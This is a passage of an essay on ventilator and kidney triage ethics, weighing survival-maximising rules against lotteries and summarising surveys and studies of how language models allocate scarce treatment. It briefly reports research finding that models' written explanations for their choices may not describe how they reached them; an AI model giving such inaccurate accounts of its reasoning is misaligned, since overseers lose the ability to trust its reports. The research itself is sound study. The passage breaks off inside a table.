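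The critic's wording may also make the objection more persuasive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes an experiment in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for a disease expected to kill 600. One plan would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in three chance of saving everybody. Described this way, the certain plan was chosen by 72% of people. Only 22% chose the same plan when it was described as one in which 400 people would die for certain. The ten deaths can likewise be described as a loss compared with the survival-maximising rule, or as ten lives that the rule gains compared with a coin toss. On either description, ten more people survive under the survival-maximising rule, so anyone who tosses the coin still needs a justification.

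### Killing and letting die

One defence is that the ten patients die of their illness and nobody at the hospital kills them. Most philosophers who reject utilitarianism think killing a person is much harder to justify than failing to save one.

James Rachels argued that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith. Warren Quinn replied that killing takes more to justify than letting die, but that the two can be equally bad when neither is justified. Similarly, the police need less reason than a neighbour does to enter a home without permission, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Jones had no justification at all, so his case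 is consistent with Quinn's view.

Even if Quinn is right, the distinction does little to justify the coin toss. When two new patients need one ventilator, the hospital lets one die and kills nobody, whichever rule it follows. People who take the distinction seriously usually agree that someone who must let either one person or five people die should let the one die. The hospital can therefore reject an accusation of homicide, but it must still explain why it failed to save ten people. Jonathan Bennett thought it was a muddle to treat "I could have prevented it, but I did not" as similar to having had nothing to do with a death.

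### Comparing the complaints

Under every rule, some patients die who would have lived with treatment. In the 100 pairs, 50 such patients die under a coin toss and 40 under the survival-maximising rule. A defender of lotteries may accept these totals but still object to adding up people's complaints. The alternative is to compare complaints one at a time and choose the rule that makes the largest complaint as small as possible.

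Suppose each patient's complaint is the chance of survival they give up, compared with being sure of the ventilator.

| Rule | Given up by the patient at 60% | Given up by the patient at 40% | Largest complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-maximising rule | 0 points | 40 points | 40 points |
| Coin toss | 30 points | 20 points | 30 points |
| Lottery weighted 60 to 40 | 24 points | 24 points | 24 points |

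If the patient with the worse prognosis gets the ventilator with probability *r*, that patient gives up 40(1 − *r*) percentage points of survival chance and the other gives up 60*r*. The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, at *r* = 0.4. This lottery loses eight lives per 100 pairs compared with always choosing the patient with the better prognosis. For any two prognoses, the same calculation gives each patient a chance of the ventilator proportional to their chance of survival. The lottery follows from the single principle of minimising the larger loss, although it can look like an arbitrary compromise between maximising and tossing a coin.

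The result depends on measuring complaints before the draw. Once a doctor has to give the ventilator to one patient, refusing the first takes away a 60% chance of living, and refusing the second takes away a 40% chance. The first patient then has the larger complaint, so the comparison favours the survival-maximising rule without adding complaints across patients. A supporter of the lottery has to explain why the chances patients held briefly before the draw should count for more than what they lose when somebody else gets the machine. The best explanation is probably that patients live under the rule for years before they fall ill, and can reasonably object to a rule that would never treat them. This explanation is stronger for a person with chronic lung disease than for somebody whose poor prognosis comes from an unlucky infection.

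### Equal standing and trust

If a hospital gave ventilators to its donors first, and in all 100 pairs the donor happened to be the patient with the 60% chance, the same 60 people would live as under the survival-maximising rule. The other patients could still object that the hospital treated them as second-class citizens, so a count of survivors leaves out something that matters.

Ranking by prognosis less clearly does the same wrong. A doctor who explains that the machine would probably not have worked says nothing about the patient's importance. The explanation is less convincing if the patient belongs to a group that always comes last, especially if bad housing or poor care made its members ill. People who live under a rule for decades may reasonably care what it implies about them, even if no crisis ever comes. But a hospital can often protect equal standing with few additional deaths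 by banning irrelevant criteria, giving reasons and hearing appeals. Anyone who would accept ten deaths for the sake of equal standing would have to show that these measures are not enough.

Some defenders add that people will trust a hospital more if it keeps to a principle. This is an argument about survival, because it assumes that people who distrust hospitals stay away and die. Suppose each person who delays seeking care loses five percentage points of their chance of survival. Distrust would then cancel the survival-maximising rule's ten-life advantage if the rule made 200 more people delay than the coin toss did. The coin toss could also reduce trust, if people learned that a hospital had let a patient with a 95% chance of survival die because of it.

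Bernard Williams warned against arguments like this in *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He thought that utilitarians and their opponents both tend to go from treating a side effect as possible to treating it as quite likely, because they want consequences to justify a feeling that never depended on them. Anyone who favours a lottery because it preserves trust should be ready to give it up if patients turn out to trust the survival-maximising rule more. If they would still keep the lottery, they have another reason for favouring it.

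### Clean hands

The critic may suspect that the other reason is vanity. Williams calls this the charge of moral self-indulgence and discusses it using the case of a man who is told to kill one person. If the man refuses, somebody else will kill that person and several others. A man who refuses seems to care more about his own innocence than about the people who will die.

Williams replies that the charge of self-indulgence concerns motives, and applies only when a person's concern has turned from others to himself. Acting out of love for Isolde is different from acting to preserve one's image as a great Tristan. A generous man thinks about what somebody needs, not about his own generosity. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, if he abandons someone who depends on him because he enjoys seeing himself as a servant of the general good. Williams does not count integrity as a motive. People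 show it by acting on their deepest commitments, which are about things other than integrity. So the man who refuses to shoot may be thinking only of the person in front of him.

This is convincing about individuals, but it is a poor defence of a hospital's rule, partly for reasons Williams gives. He sets aside decisions by people in public office, because citizens expect officials to achieve results that may involve distasteful acts, which raises a real question about what role an official's own moral judgement should play. He also takes it as evidence of sincerity when people suffer for their own refusal, but when a health department adopts a lottery, the harm falls on patients.

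According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm argues that a machine can violate a person's moral status as a human can, but that reasons based on an agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine without experiences. Because software has no moral integrity of its own to protect, a designer who wants to build a constraint into a triage AI should justify it by what it does for patients. The integrity of the doctors who carry out the AI's recommendations is a separate matter, which becomes important when they have to take a ventilator away from someone.

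### Breaking a rule once to prevent five breaches

Constraints also face a puzzle that Samuel Scheffler made well known in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). Suppose a regional health director believes it is wrong to take ventilators from patients who are using them. Five hospitals are each about to take one, and the director can stop them only by ordering one removal. If these removals are so bad, it seems irrational to let five happen to avoid ordering one.

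The usual answer is that each person must obey the constraints themselves, but nobody has a duty to maximise how often people obey them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) traces one family of such theories to the idea that each of us must keep our own conduct moral. But it also reports the worry that this focus on oneself is unattractive, which brings back the charge of self-indulgence.

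A better answer starts from the patient. Quinn argued that if others could injure or kill someone whenever they stood to gain more than that person would lose, the person's body would not really be their own. It would seem to belong to the community, to be used for the greatest overall benefit. On this view, the patient whose ventilator the director wants has a protection that the director may not set aside to help other patients, however many would benefit. The five patients in the other hospitals have the same protection, and their doctors wrong them by ignoring it.

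Scheffler himself later partly defended the distinction between doing and allowing. He argued in 2004 that people who hold each other to moral requirements must already attach special importance to what they do, because controlling their own conduct is something they do. He also argued that whether someone deserves blame does not depend on whether blaming them would have the best outcome. He concluded that requirements which treat people only as means to good results are unstable.

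None of this helps much with lotteries. Quinn's argument is about protecting people from what others do to their bodies, whereas a new patient who needs a ventilator is asking for help. If the aim is fairness in giving help, a health department could sensibly try to make the whole system as fair as possible, even if that means allowing one unfair decision to prevent five.

### A limit on what a principle may cost

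Threshold deontologists accept moral constraints but think they give way when the consequences of following them would be bad enough. Holzer and colleagues adapted this approach to weigh survival against justice. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) that, on this view, one may not kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but at some larger number the killing becomes permissible or even mandatory. Michael Moore, also a legal philosopher, defended the position in a 1989 article on torture.

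Alexander thinks any such threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is ten, preventing nine deaths does not justify the killing but preventing ten does, although the tenth person is no more important than the ninth. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Moore (2018) summarises Alexander's worry that thresholds are alien to the theory and are added in desperation to escape devastating counterexamples.

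Moore replies that duties differ in stringency and that the most stringent one prevails. If a duty to rescue becomes more stringent as more people need rescuing, it will at some point become more stringent than the duty not to kill, and that point is the threshold. One more person can make the difference there, just as one more gram can tip a scale. A defender can also admit that the threshold is vague, since a speed limit of 50 km/h is still useful even though 49 would have been about as good.

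This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds do not belong in the theory, but it does not tell a designer where to set one. Although a doctor can work with a vague limit, a program requires a specific number, which someone must justify to the patients just below it.

The designer must also decide whether to limit the total number of extra deaths or the average per decision. Suppose a hospital uses a lottery unless doing so would lead to ten or more extra expected deaths. If it can treat only one of two patients, whose chances of survival with treatment are 60% and 40%, tossing a coin adds only 0.1 expected deaths, so the hospital tosses the coin. Over 100 such pairs the total reaches ten, so it must not. Identical patients would then have different rights depending on how many others fell ill. Limiting the average per draw avoids this. The limit should be far lower for lotteries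 than for killing, because in a lottery the hospital is only choosing whom to save.

### Four cases

The differences between these views become clearer as tossing a coin loses more lives on average. In the last of the four cases below, one patient needs the whole supply of a drug that would otherwise certainly save five. The final column uses an invented limit, under which the hospital tosses a coin only if doing so loses no more than a quarter of a life on average.

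| Case | Average cost of one coin toss | Maximise survival | Minimise the largest complaint before the draw | Coin toss up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patients at 50% | 0 | Either patient | Coin toss | Coin toss |
| 60% against 40% | 0.1 lives | Treat the 60% | Lottery weighted 60 to 40 | Coin toss |
| 95% against 5% | 0.45 lives | Treat the 95% | Lottery weighted 95 to 5 | Treat the 95% |
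| Five patients against one | 2 lives | Save the five | Coin toss | Save the five |

When two patients have equal prognoses, the critic has no objection to a coin toss, because it does not lower expected survival. It also leaves neither patient with a larger complaint than the other before the coin is tossed. But someone who maximises survival could equally well pick the taller patient, and a defender of equal standing can explain what is wrong with that.

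Reasonable people can disagree about using a lottery when one patient has a 60% chance of survival and the other has 40%. The gap is large enough to matter over many pairs, but the patient with the 40% chance has a great deal to lose and is not a much worse candidate. Comparing the complaints each patient could make before the draw gives a real reason for some kind of lottery. A hospital that uses one accepts eight to ten extra deaths per 100 pairs, and should say so openly.

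When one patient has a 95% chance of surviving with treatment and another has 5%, the case for a coin toss fails, because it would lead to many more deaths while giving the second patient only a small chance of survival. A weighted lottery would lead to far fewer extra deaths, but it would help the second patient so little that it hardly seems worth holding.

Comparing complaints one at a time does worst when the choice is between one patient and five. It supports Taurek's coin toss, and would still support it if the choice were between one and fifty. People who hold a threshold view avoid that result by letting the number of lives count, so they have to accept that complaints add up once enough of them are on one side. People who want lotteries only for close cases have to accept this too.

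The invented limit gives plausible answers in all four cases, but a limit of a twentieth of a life would rule out the coin toss when the chances are 60% and 40%, and a limit of half a life would allow it when they are 95% and 5%. The higher limit seems clearly too generous, but the argument for the lower one is much harder to dismiss.

### Taking a ventilator away

In every case so far, the patients have all been waiting for treatment. The survival-maximising rule can also require taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, and the distinction between killing and letting die then matters much more.

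Davis (2020), in *Withdrawing ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic*, describes a patient who is improving slowly and needs a ventilator for four more weeks. Another patient will soon need one for two weeks, and the hospital expects a third to need one for the two weeks after that. Moving the ventilator would save two people instead of one. Davis thinks moving it would be killing the first patient, and compares it to killing a healthy person and using the organs to save five others. He allows that saving 10, 20 or 50 people might justify it, so he holds a threshold view.

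Many bioethicists deny any difference between withdrawing a treatment and withholding it. An article in Health Progress, a Catholic health journal, quotes a claim that mainstream American bioethics and Catholic healthcare ethics agree on this, and that a hospital may therefore move a ventilator from a patient with a dismal prognosis to one with a good prognosis. But the idea took hold in debates about treatment that no longer helped the patient, whereas reallocation takes away treatment that does help.

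McGee and Carter (2021) argue in *The Equivalence Thesis and the Last Ventilator* that withholding and withdrawing treatment are not always morally equivalent. They borrow Heidi Malm's distinction between comparison cases, in which we judge withholding in one situation against withdrawing in another, and conflict cases, in which someone must choose between the two. In *Withdrawing and withholding treatment are not always morally equivalent*, they ask us to imagine that patients A and B have the same chance of survival, and A gets the ventilator by winning a fair coin toss. There is no reason to reopen the decision and move the ventilator to B. A hospital can only withdraw treatment it has already allocated, so withdrawal always means revisiting an earlier decision, which will usually have been fair.

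McGee and Carter are right about that case, but it shows only that an earlier fair decision has some weight. Since A and B have equal prospects, even a slight reason is enough to justify leaving A alone. McGee and Carter accept that saving more lives might outweigh the earlier decision, for example if A had a 20–50% chance of survival and B a 50–80% chance.

Davis's claim that withdrawal is killing would be a much stronger objection, but his comparison with taking a healthy person's organs is weak. The healthy person would live without the surgeons' help, while the ventilated patient is alive because of the hospital's machine and staff. Kamm thinks letting die is easier to justify than killing, partly because the victim loses only life they would have had with the other person's help. Jeff McMahan counts removing aid as allowing harm if the person who removes it also provided it, and the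 aid either needs continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. A hospital that withdraws its own ventilator meets this test. Quinn and Bennett would disagree, since they count removing a barrier to harm as doing harm. Other philosophers put such cases in a third category between doing and allowing harm.

McMahan's test also explains why reallocating a ventilator seems much worse when it belongs to a chronically ill patient who brought it to hospital. Taking it to give to another patient would be like removing a safety net that someone else had put up, which McMahan would count as doing harm.

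Some writers have tried to justify reallocation with the doctrine of double effect, which permits some acts that have a foreseen but unintended bad effect. Critics reply that the doctrine applies to a single act with two effects, such as giving morphine that relieves pain but slows breathing. They argue that disconnecting one patient and connecting another are separate acts, and only the second saves anybody.

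The four cases look different when someone is already on the machine. The table shows the average result if a hospital makes the same swap 100 times. In the last row, the patient on the machine would certainly recover, and the five newcomers could all use the freed machine one after another.

| Ventilator user against newcomer | Users who die but would have lived | Newcomers saved | Newcomers saved for each such user |
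|---|---|---|---|
| 50% against 50% | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 40% against 60% | 40 | 60 | 1.5 |
| 5% against 95% | 5 | 95 | 19 |
| One certain to live against five | 100 | 500 | 5 |

If these removals are killings, the swaps in the second row are very hard to defend, because few people who accept constraints would kill 40 patients to save 60. Even if the removals only withdraw aid, an earlier fair decision and the patient's reliance on it could outweigh a gain of 20 lives in 100 swaps. In the third row, nearly all the removed patients would have died anyway, so someone with Davis's view could accept those swaps if his numbers referred only to users who would otherwise have survived. If he counted every removal as a killing, saving 95 people through 100 killings would fall far short of what he requires. The German ban on reallocation would have forbidden the swaps in every row.

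The lawyers Perry and Zarsky, in *Tragic Allocation Challenges in the COVID-19 Era*, favour reallocating ventilators. They think it can make allocation fairer because more patients get a turn and a doctor's first decision is no longer final. They argue that a patient's claim to keep the ventilator is much weaker if the hospital explained in advance that it might be reassigned. New York's guidelines recommend telling patients that the ventilator is for a trial period. This notice changes what a patient can fairly complain about, but it does little for patients who arrived unconscious or had no real choice but to accept.

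Moving ventilators between patients also loses some of the lives it is meant to save. Doctors have to disconnect one patient and intubate another, which is risky for both, and the machine is idle in the meantime. New York's guidelines warn that if newcomers with better prospects keep arriving, no patient may get enough time to recover. A survival-maximising rule should count these losses, and it would then leave the ventilator with its current patient when the difference in prognosis is small. *Ethics of reallocating ventilators in the covid-19 pandemic* also raises the concern that the patients who lose their ventilators may disproportionately be older, disabled or from minority communities.

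Doctors who disconnect a patient may also face legal action for negligence, battery or even homicide, and Perry and Zarsky want the law to protect those who follow a proper protocol. They cite a Johns Hopkins study in which more than 40% of lay participants still opposed reallocation or felt ambivalent after discussing it. An overwhelming majority of health professionals accepted it, though the professionals worried about the distress of carrying it out.

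Williams's essay helps explain that distress. He argued that we cannot want people to have deep commitments to others and also want them to drop those commitments whenever doing so would save more lives. Most patients would want a doctor who hates to disconnect someone who is improving, and such a doctor will sometimes refuse even when the swap would save more lives. The Pittsburgh framework eases the conflict by giving allocation decisions to a team that is not treating the patient, though someone at the bedside still has to remove the tube.

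## What the public and language models choose

Philosophers disagree about whether a fairer rule can be worth additional deaths. Researchers have put versions of this question to the public, doctors and, more recently, language models.

In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts on medical decision-making to choose between two ways of screening a population. The budget would pay for either a cheaper test for everyone or a better test for only some people. Many people in all three groups chose the test for everyone, even though the better test would prevent more deaths overall.

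Respondents accepted extra deaths for the sake of equality in a screening programme, but that is easier to accept than it would be in a ventilator shortage. Everyone screened gets some kind of test, whereas a patient who loses a draw for a ventilator gets nothing. Denying some people the better test also seems arbitrary because they are no harder to help than those who would get it, while a doctor who chooses a patient with a 60% chance of survival over one with a 40% chance has a medical reason.

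### Two thousand people and one ventilator

In August 2023, Keßler and Krumpal used an online panel to ask 1,998 people in North America and Europe who should get a ventilator. Participants imagined that they sat on an ethics committee. They were shown ten pairs of patients, with one ventilator for each pair, and the patient who went without it had almost no chance of surviving. Each patient had eight randomly assigned traits, including a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of survival. Participants had to pick a patient in the first five pairs, but in the last five they could also leave the choice to an equal-chance draw.

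The table shows how much each trait changed a patient's chance of getting the ventilator in the first five pairs, averaged over all the other traits.

| Trait | Compared with | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of survival | 20% chance | +29.9 |
| 50% chance of survival | 20% chance | +18.6 |
| Aged 75 | Aged 25 | −28.3 |
| Aged 50 | Aged 25 | −11.5 |
| Has children | No children | +9.4 |
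| Vaccinated | Not vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Does volunteer work | Does none | +3.8 |
| Overweight | Not overweight | −3 |
| Disabled | Not disabled | −1 (not statistically significant) |
| Already on the ventilator | Not yet on it | No effect |

When a draw was available, participants chose it in 20.3% of pairs. About 62% chose it at least once, and they chose it in fewer than two of their five pairs on average. Participants also rated the fairness of eight procedures from 1 to 6. Treating the patient with the best prognosis scored highest (5.0), followed by treating the youngest first (4.4) and the sickest first (4.2). First come, first served scored 3.3, and a lottery scored lowest (2.4).

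These participants clearly disliked a lottery that ignores everything about the patients, but they may not object to one when the patients' chances of survival are close. The two patients in each pair had either the same chance of survival or chances at least 30 percentage points apart, so nobody had to choose between, for example, a patient with a 60% chance and one with a 40% chance. The 20.3% figure also combines pairs with equal and unequal prognoses, and choosing randomly between patients with equal prognoses does not reduce expected survival. In the survey that Savulescu describes, coin tossing became much more popular as the gap in prognosis narrowed.

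Participants did not simply maximise survival either. If the effects in the table can be added together, about 80% of people would choose a patient with an 80% chance of survival over one with a 20% chance, averaging over the patients' other traits. But if the patient with the 80% chance is 75 years old and the other is 25, the effects of age and survival chance nearly cancel, and only about 52% would choose the older patient. In 100 such pairs, these choices would save about 51 people, while always treating the patient more likely to survive would save 80. The choices make more sense as an attempt to save life-years. If the younger patient could expect 55 more years and the older one 12, treating the younger would save 11 years of life on average and treating the older 9.6.

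By the same reasoning, having children also made up for a chance of survival roughly 15 to 20 percentage points lower. Keßler and Krumpal note that most experts would reject rewarding social contributions in a medical emergency. Someone who cites this survey against lotteries therefore has to explain, with reasons from outside the survey, why the participants were right about lotteries but wrong about parents.

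In the survey, whether a patient was already on the ventilator made no difference, although many lay participants in the Johns Hopkins study had doubts about reallocating ventilators. The survey listed ventilator use as one of eight traits in a patient's profile, which may have made reallocation seem less like taking a ventilator away from someone.

### Models that fix on one trait

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people's choices with those of nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who needed the same kidney. The patients in each pair differed in age, drinking before diagnosis, number of dependents, or some combination of these. Each model answered the full set 60 times.

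The models mostly agreed with the human majority when patients differed only in age or drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They disagreed with the majority more about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer of them. The models also varied much less than people did. About 17% of the human responses went against the majority choice, while each model departed from its own usual choice in 0.2% to 6% of its responses.

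Another experiment combined age, drinking and general health into eight patient profiles and compared every profile with every other. The 289 human participants tended to put age first, but might choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other traits. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

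A habit like this could lose as many lives as a lottery without giving patients a fair chance. Suppose a model always chose the younger patient in the 100 pairs with survival chances of 60% and 40%, and age was unrelated to prognosis. It would save 50 people on average, the same as a coin toss, but no older patient would get a ventilator.

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin to the 14 pairs, people used it fairly evenly across the scenarios, but the models rarely used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but much less than people. Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients are too similar", did not make the models choose it often.

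The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. This raised the best model's accuracy at predicting other decisions by the same people from 58% to 77%, or from 45% to 66% when people could also flip a coin. The models learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. A hospital that trained a model on its staff's decisions could therefore get one that flips coins about as often as the staff would, but often for different patients.

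### Blame without consequences

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, three of the same researchers (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) got almost the opposite result with a different scenario. They tested 19 configurations of 12 models, running seven of the models both with and without a reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before answering. In the scenarios, two patients needed a kidney, and one had a habit that can damage the kidneys, such as smoking or heavy drinking.

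The models rated that patient's responsibility for the habit at 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as the 4.42 average among people in an earlier study. But the models chose to allocate the kidney at random in 82.6% of trials, while 67.6% of people gave it to the patient without the habit. The models also rated deciding on the basis of the habit as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

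The close match on blame comes from a different set of scenarios than the allocation results. In the allocation scenarios, the models gave the patient lower blame ratings than people did. For example, their average rating of the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure was 3.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for people. Much of that difference arose because the models gave lower ratings to patients who could not have known the risk, whereas people rated patients almost the same whether or not they knew.

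The version in which the patient knew the risk is therefore a better test of the claimed gap between blame and allocation. In that version, the models rated the patient's responsibility for the kidney failure at 5.1, almost the same as people did, yet chose the patient without the habit in only 24% of trials. So the gap is real, although comparing the two headline figures makes it look more clear-cut than it is.

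Turning on reasoning increased random allocation from 81.5% to 88.0% in the seven models tested both ways. Two models accounted for most of the increase, and the other five rarely chose the patient without the habit even with reasoning off. The conversation format had a larger effect. Random allocation fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation instead of a long session. One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the patient without the habit and never chose at random.

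Hosseini and colleagues also examined written explanations from five configurations. In 279 trials the model held the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, and in 97% of these it acknowledged the responsibility in its explanation and then appealed to fairness. The models can evidently give an egalitarian reason for their choice, but that reason may not have produced the choice, because a model's explanation need not describe how it reached its answer.

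Nobody in this experiment had to accept fewer survivors, because the scenario stated that both patients had the same prospects of recovery and the same life expectancy. A random draw would save as many people on average as choosing either patient, so a designer who maximises survival could allow it to break ties.

### How the two kidney studies could disagree

The experiments with a random option differed in several ways at once.

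| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the patients differed | Age, drinking, dependents | A harmful habit, now stopped |
| Prospects after a transplant | Not in the patients' profiles | Stated to be equal |
| Models | Nine, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Twelve, eight of them released in 2026 |
| Use of the random option | Rare | 82.6% of trials |

Hosseini and colleagues argue that models readily choose between patients who differ in something commonly thought relevant, such as age or health, but choose randomly when the only difference is blame. Wording does not explain the contrast, because when they reran their scenario with five models and replaced "decide randomly" with "flip a coin", the models still chose that option in 73.5% of trials, compared with 79.3% under the original wording.

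Some of the pairs in the earlier study differed only in drinking, and there the models favoured the lighter drinker instead of flipping a coin, which is a problem for their explanation. The statement about equal prospects may explain the difference. A model can treat heavy drinking as a sign that the new kidney will fail sooner unless it is told that prospects are equal, in which case drinking is relevant only to what the patient deserves. If this is right, the models prefer patients who seem likely to do better and draw lots when prospects are equal, which is close to the proposal in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for patients with similar prognoses.

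The newer models may also simply behave differently from the older ones. Llama 3.3 70B is the only model that both studies tested. Testing the same models on one scenario, with and without the statement about equal prospects, would help separate these explanations.

### Equal distribution in rare diseases

Research on rare diseases could be read as evidence that models prefer equality even when patients' needs differ. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 short cases, each with two medically defensible options. Each option served one of four principles of medical ethics: respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), the patient's benefit (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), or justice in using scarce resources. Every model chose justice most often, in 57% to 70% of the cases where it was available. Most of those choices were for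 equal distribution, not priority for the neediest.

However, Zhao and colleagues define equal distribution in these cases by asking whether a very expensive therapy, such as one costing $2 million a year, is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. This differs from giving each patient an equal chance. Refusing the therapy might save more lives by leaving money for other patients, so someone who wants to maximise survival could also refuse it. A model's refusal is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept deaths for equality.

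The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision in the case. In the three GPT models that the researchers analysed for this, the odds of choosing the option that respected autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did, and the odds of choosing the patient's benefit were 4.2 times as high. Any effect on the preference for justice is unclear, because only two cases about justice had an individual decision-maker.

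Even the clearer effects may not come from the decision-maker alone. The researchers compared different cases rather than changing the decision-maker within the same case, and committees may face different kinds of problems from individuals. GPT-4.1, one of the three GPT models, also drafted all the cases, though people with medical or biomedical backgrounds reviewed them.

Agreement among the 11 models in favour of justice is weaker evidence for it than agreement among 11 independent judges would be. Developers train language models on overlapping text and often by similar methods, so the models can share a habit for reasons unrelated to its merits. The study had no human participants to compare the models with.

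### When doctors disagree

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 25 American physicians and 12 models, then inferred from the choices how much weight each gave to the same four principles. Eight models had priorities within the range found among the physicians. The other four gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the total weight, compared with about 44% for the physicians as a group.

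These weights are rough. When other physicians relabelled which principles each option served, the top priority changed for half the models, although mostly the same models remained closest to the doctors overall. Many of the dilemmas concern the treatment of one patient, such as whether to keep somebody in hospital against their will, so a model could agree with doctors about these and still disagree with them about which of two patients should get the only ventilator.

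The finding about consistency is more useful for triage. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians supported the same option. Each model answered every case ten times. In 82% of cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that models varied their answers more when physicians were more divided.

If doctors disagree about which of two patients should get a ventilator, the result depends partly on who is on duty. This is not a fair lottery, but it gives each patient some chance. A single model used across many hospitals could remove that chance for one of them. If it always prefers the younger patient, the older one will go without the ventilator at every hospital that uses it, and asking the model again will not reveal that reasonable doctors would have disagreed.

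### Changing a model's default

A designer need not accept a model's usual choice. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied whether models send people to an emergency department, a decision about one patient at a time. They asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. From the two answers they worked out how heavily the model weighed a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. This relative weight varied widely between models and changed with the amount of reasoning.

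The researchers then stated the ratio in the prompt. When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it referred rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Most of the more capable models followed such instructions closely, though two Claude models adjusted less than the instructions required. This suggests that a model's preference for random allocation might also change if a hospital told it to maximise survival, or to draw lots only when prognoses were close.

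None of these experiments on language models includes the option of drawing lots between two patients with stated, unequal chances of survival, so none measures how many lives a model would give up to offer patients an equal chance of treatment. Researchers could show people and models the same pairs of patients, with survival chances of 50% and 50%, 60% and 40%, and 95% and 5%, and see how wide the gap has to be before each stops drawing lots.

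## How a designer should build and justify the rule

Hospitals can change how a language model chooses between patients by changing its instructions, and they can set a simpler program to follow almost any rule. Somebody has to decide what the rule should be, write it precisely enough for a computer to apply, and defend it to the patients who are worse off under it.

### What changes when software applies the rule

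A programmer has to enter a figure for how much a better chance of survival should count against a longer stay on the ventilator, whereas a doctor can choose between two patients without working that out. Savulescu considers this requirement an advantage. In what he calls algorithmic bioethics, policy-makers set out their values in a decision tree, so that critics can see each value and propose removing it or changing its place in the tree. Values are easier to hide without a decision tree. In Britain, many people believed that an age limit for ventilators would break discrimination law, so doctors used "frailty" instead. Savulescu regards frailty as a proxy for the probability, length and quality of survival, but a patient refused intensive care for being too frail might never have learned that quality of life had counted against them.

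Software can also contain a hidden value judgement. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) describes a program that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used past medical spending to measure need. Black patients had used fewer services even when insured, so the program underestimated their need. A designer should therefore publish both what a triage AI predicts and how it ranks patients, and explain why the prediction is a good measure of what triage is meant to achieve.

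A single program also makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose 50 hospitals each face the 100 pairs of patients with 60% and 40% chances of survival, and a fault reverses the ranking in ten pairs at each hospital. Each hospital would lose two lives on average, or 100 in total. Fifty teams of doctors that each misjudged ten pairs would lose just as many, but their mistakes would probably affect many kinds of patients, whereas the program's might all affect one kind, such as people with long-standing kidney disease. However, one correction to the program would protect patients at all 50 hospitals.

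Responsibility for such deaths can be hard to assign. According to *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, it depends on how much control people had and what they could foresee. It usually lies with the treating doctor, unless the technology failed in a way the doctor could not have discovered. Designers are responsible if they do not make clear which values a system maximises. In crisis triage, however, the treating doctor may not have chosen the program or its rule. Kim (2025), in *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence in emergency medicine*, reviews 27 papers and reports a concern that developers may escape liability by warning in advance that their product can make errors. Proposed remedies include making vendors liable even without fault and setting up a compensation fund paid for by everyone involved.

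A sensible division of responsibility would make the body that adopts the rule answer for the rule's values, the developer for whether the software follows the rule as accurately as advertised, and the hospital for its data and for acting on known faults.

Some people conclude that nobody should hand these decisions to software, and the evidence for doing so is thin. In a search that ended in July 2025, Kim found no prospective clinical study of an AI triage system, only tests on past records. Doctors may rely too heavily on a program that does not show the uncertainty in its results, and patients worry that they won't be able to ask questions. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* also warns of "machine paternalism", in which a program applies its programmers' values instead of the patient's. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, ranked cancer treatments by how much they lengthened life, though some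 patients care more about quality of life.

The objection about paternalism is weaker in triage than in treating a single patient. A patient can refuse a ventilator, but cannot expect the hospital to adopt whichever ranking would favour them. The other objections are good reasons to test the software and keep a person in charge of each decision, but they don't justify leaving the rule unwritten, because tired doctors would then apply their own rules, which nobody could check.

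### Six designs and one pair of patients

The survival-maximising rule is an optimisation problem with one limit, the number of ventilators. Ferzana, who also treats allocation as an optimisation problem, recommends adding explicit limits for fairness. A designer can also change the quantity the program maximises, or remove part of the decision from the program. The table shows how six designs affect the patients in the 100 pairs.

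| Design | Setting in this example | Chance of living, patient at 60% | Chance of living, patient at 40% | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival-maximising rule | No changes | 60% | 0% | 60 |
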